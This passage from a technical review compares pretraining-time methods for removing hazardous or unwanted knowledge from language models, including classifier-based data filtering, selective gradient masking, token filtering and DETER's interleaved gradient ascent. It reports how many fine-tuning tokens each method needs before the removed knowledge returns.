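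O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents and used it to label the rest. This weakens one argument for UNDO, that labelling a whole pretraining corpus is impractical. UNDO's advantage is clearer when a trained model already exists, because filtering the data would then mean retraining from scratch.

Automatic labels contain errors, though. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A less strict filter would let more hazardous text through. The paper's alternative, selective gradient masking, sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject updates only that part, and the developer sets those weights to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject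 also mostly updated that part, which makes the method less sensitive to documents that the labelling misses.

They tested this by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then counted how many tokens of biology text the model needed to return to normal performance on the subject. It needed 13 million after RMU, 85 million after a filter that removed only biology articles, and 92 million after either gradient masking or a stricter filter. Masking kept more general knowledge than either filter for the same amount of forgetting, but it slowed training by 6%.

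Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can also reduce the side effects of filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that this gives a better trade-off than document filtering, becomes more effective in larger models and still works with imperfect labels.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also used the removed documents to train against the subject. Every 50 steps, they interrupted pretraining for one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of these documents. They applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

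| Method | 113M parameters | 521M parameters | 1,030M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering + RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering + gradient ascent | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, gradient ascent multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20 and raised the loss on general text by only 0.01 compared with an unfiltered model. The fine-tuning still amounted to only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. The figure from O'Brien and colleagues is much larger, at 300 million tokens, but the tests differ. A model may learn to predict medical papers partly by picking up their style, which would not help it answer difficult questions. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs.

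Glarou and Jaggi also tried other losses in place of gradient ascent, using the smallest model and one fine-tuning run per loss. These included maximum entropy, the entropy loss from PALU and the target from Unilogit. They also tried two reference distributions, one from an earlier checkpoint of the same model and one from a smaller model trained on the filtered text. None gave as good a trade-off between resistance to fine-tuning and general performance as gradient ascent, which specifies no target.

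Yuan and colleagues found the opposite when they unlearned facts from finished models. Gradient ascent did much more damage there than maximum entropy. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the difference arises because ordinary pretraining continues between their gradient-ascent steps. This keeps supporting useful predictions, so the suppression loss doesn't need a target for where the probability should go.
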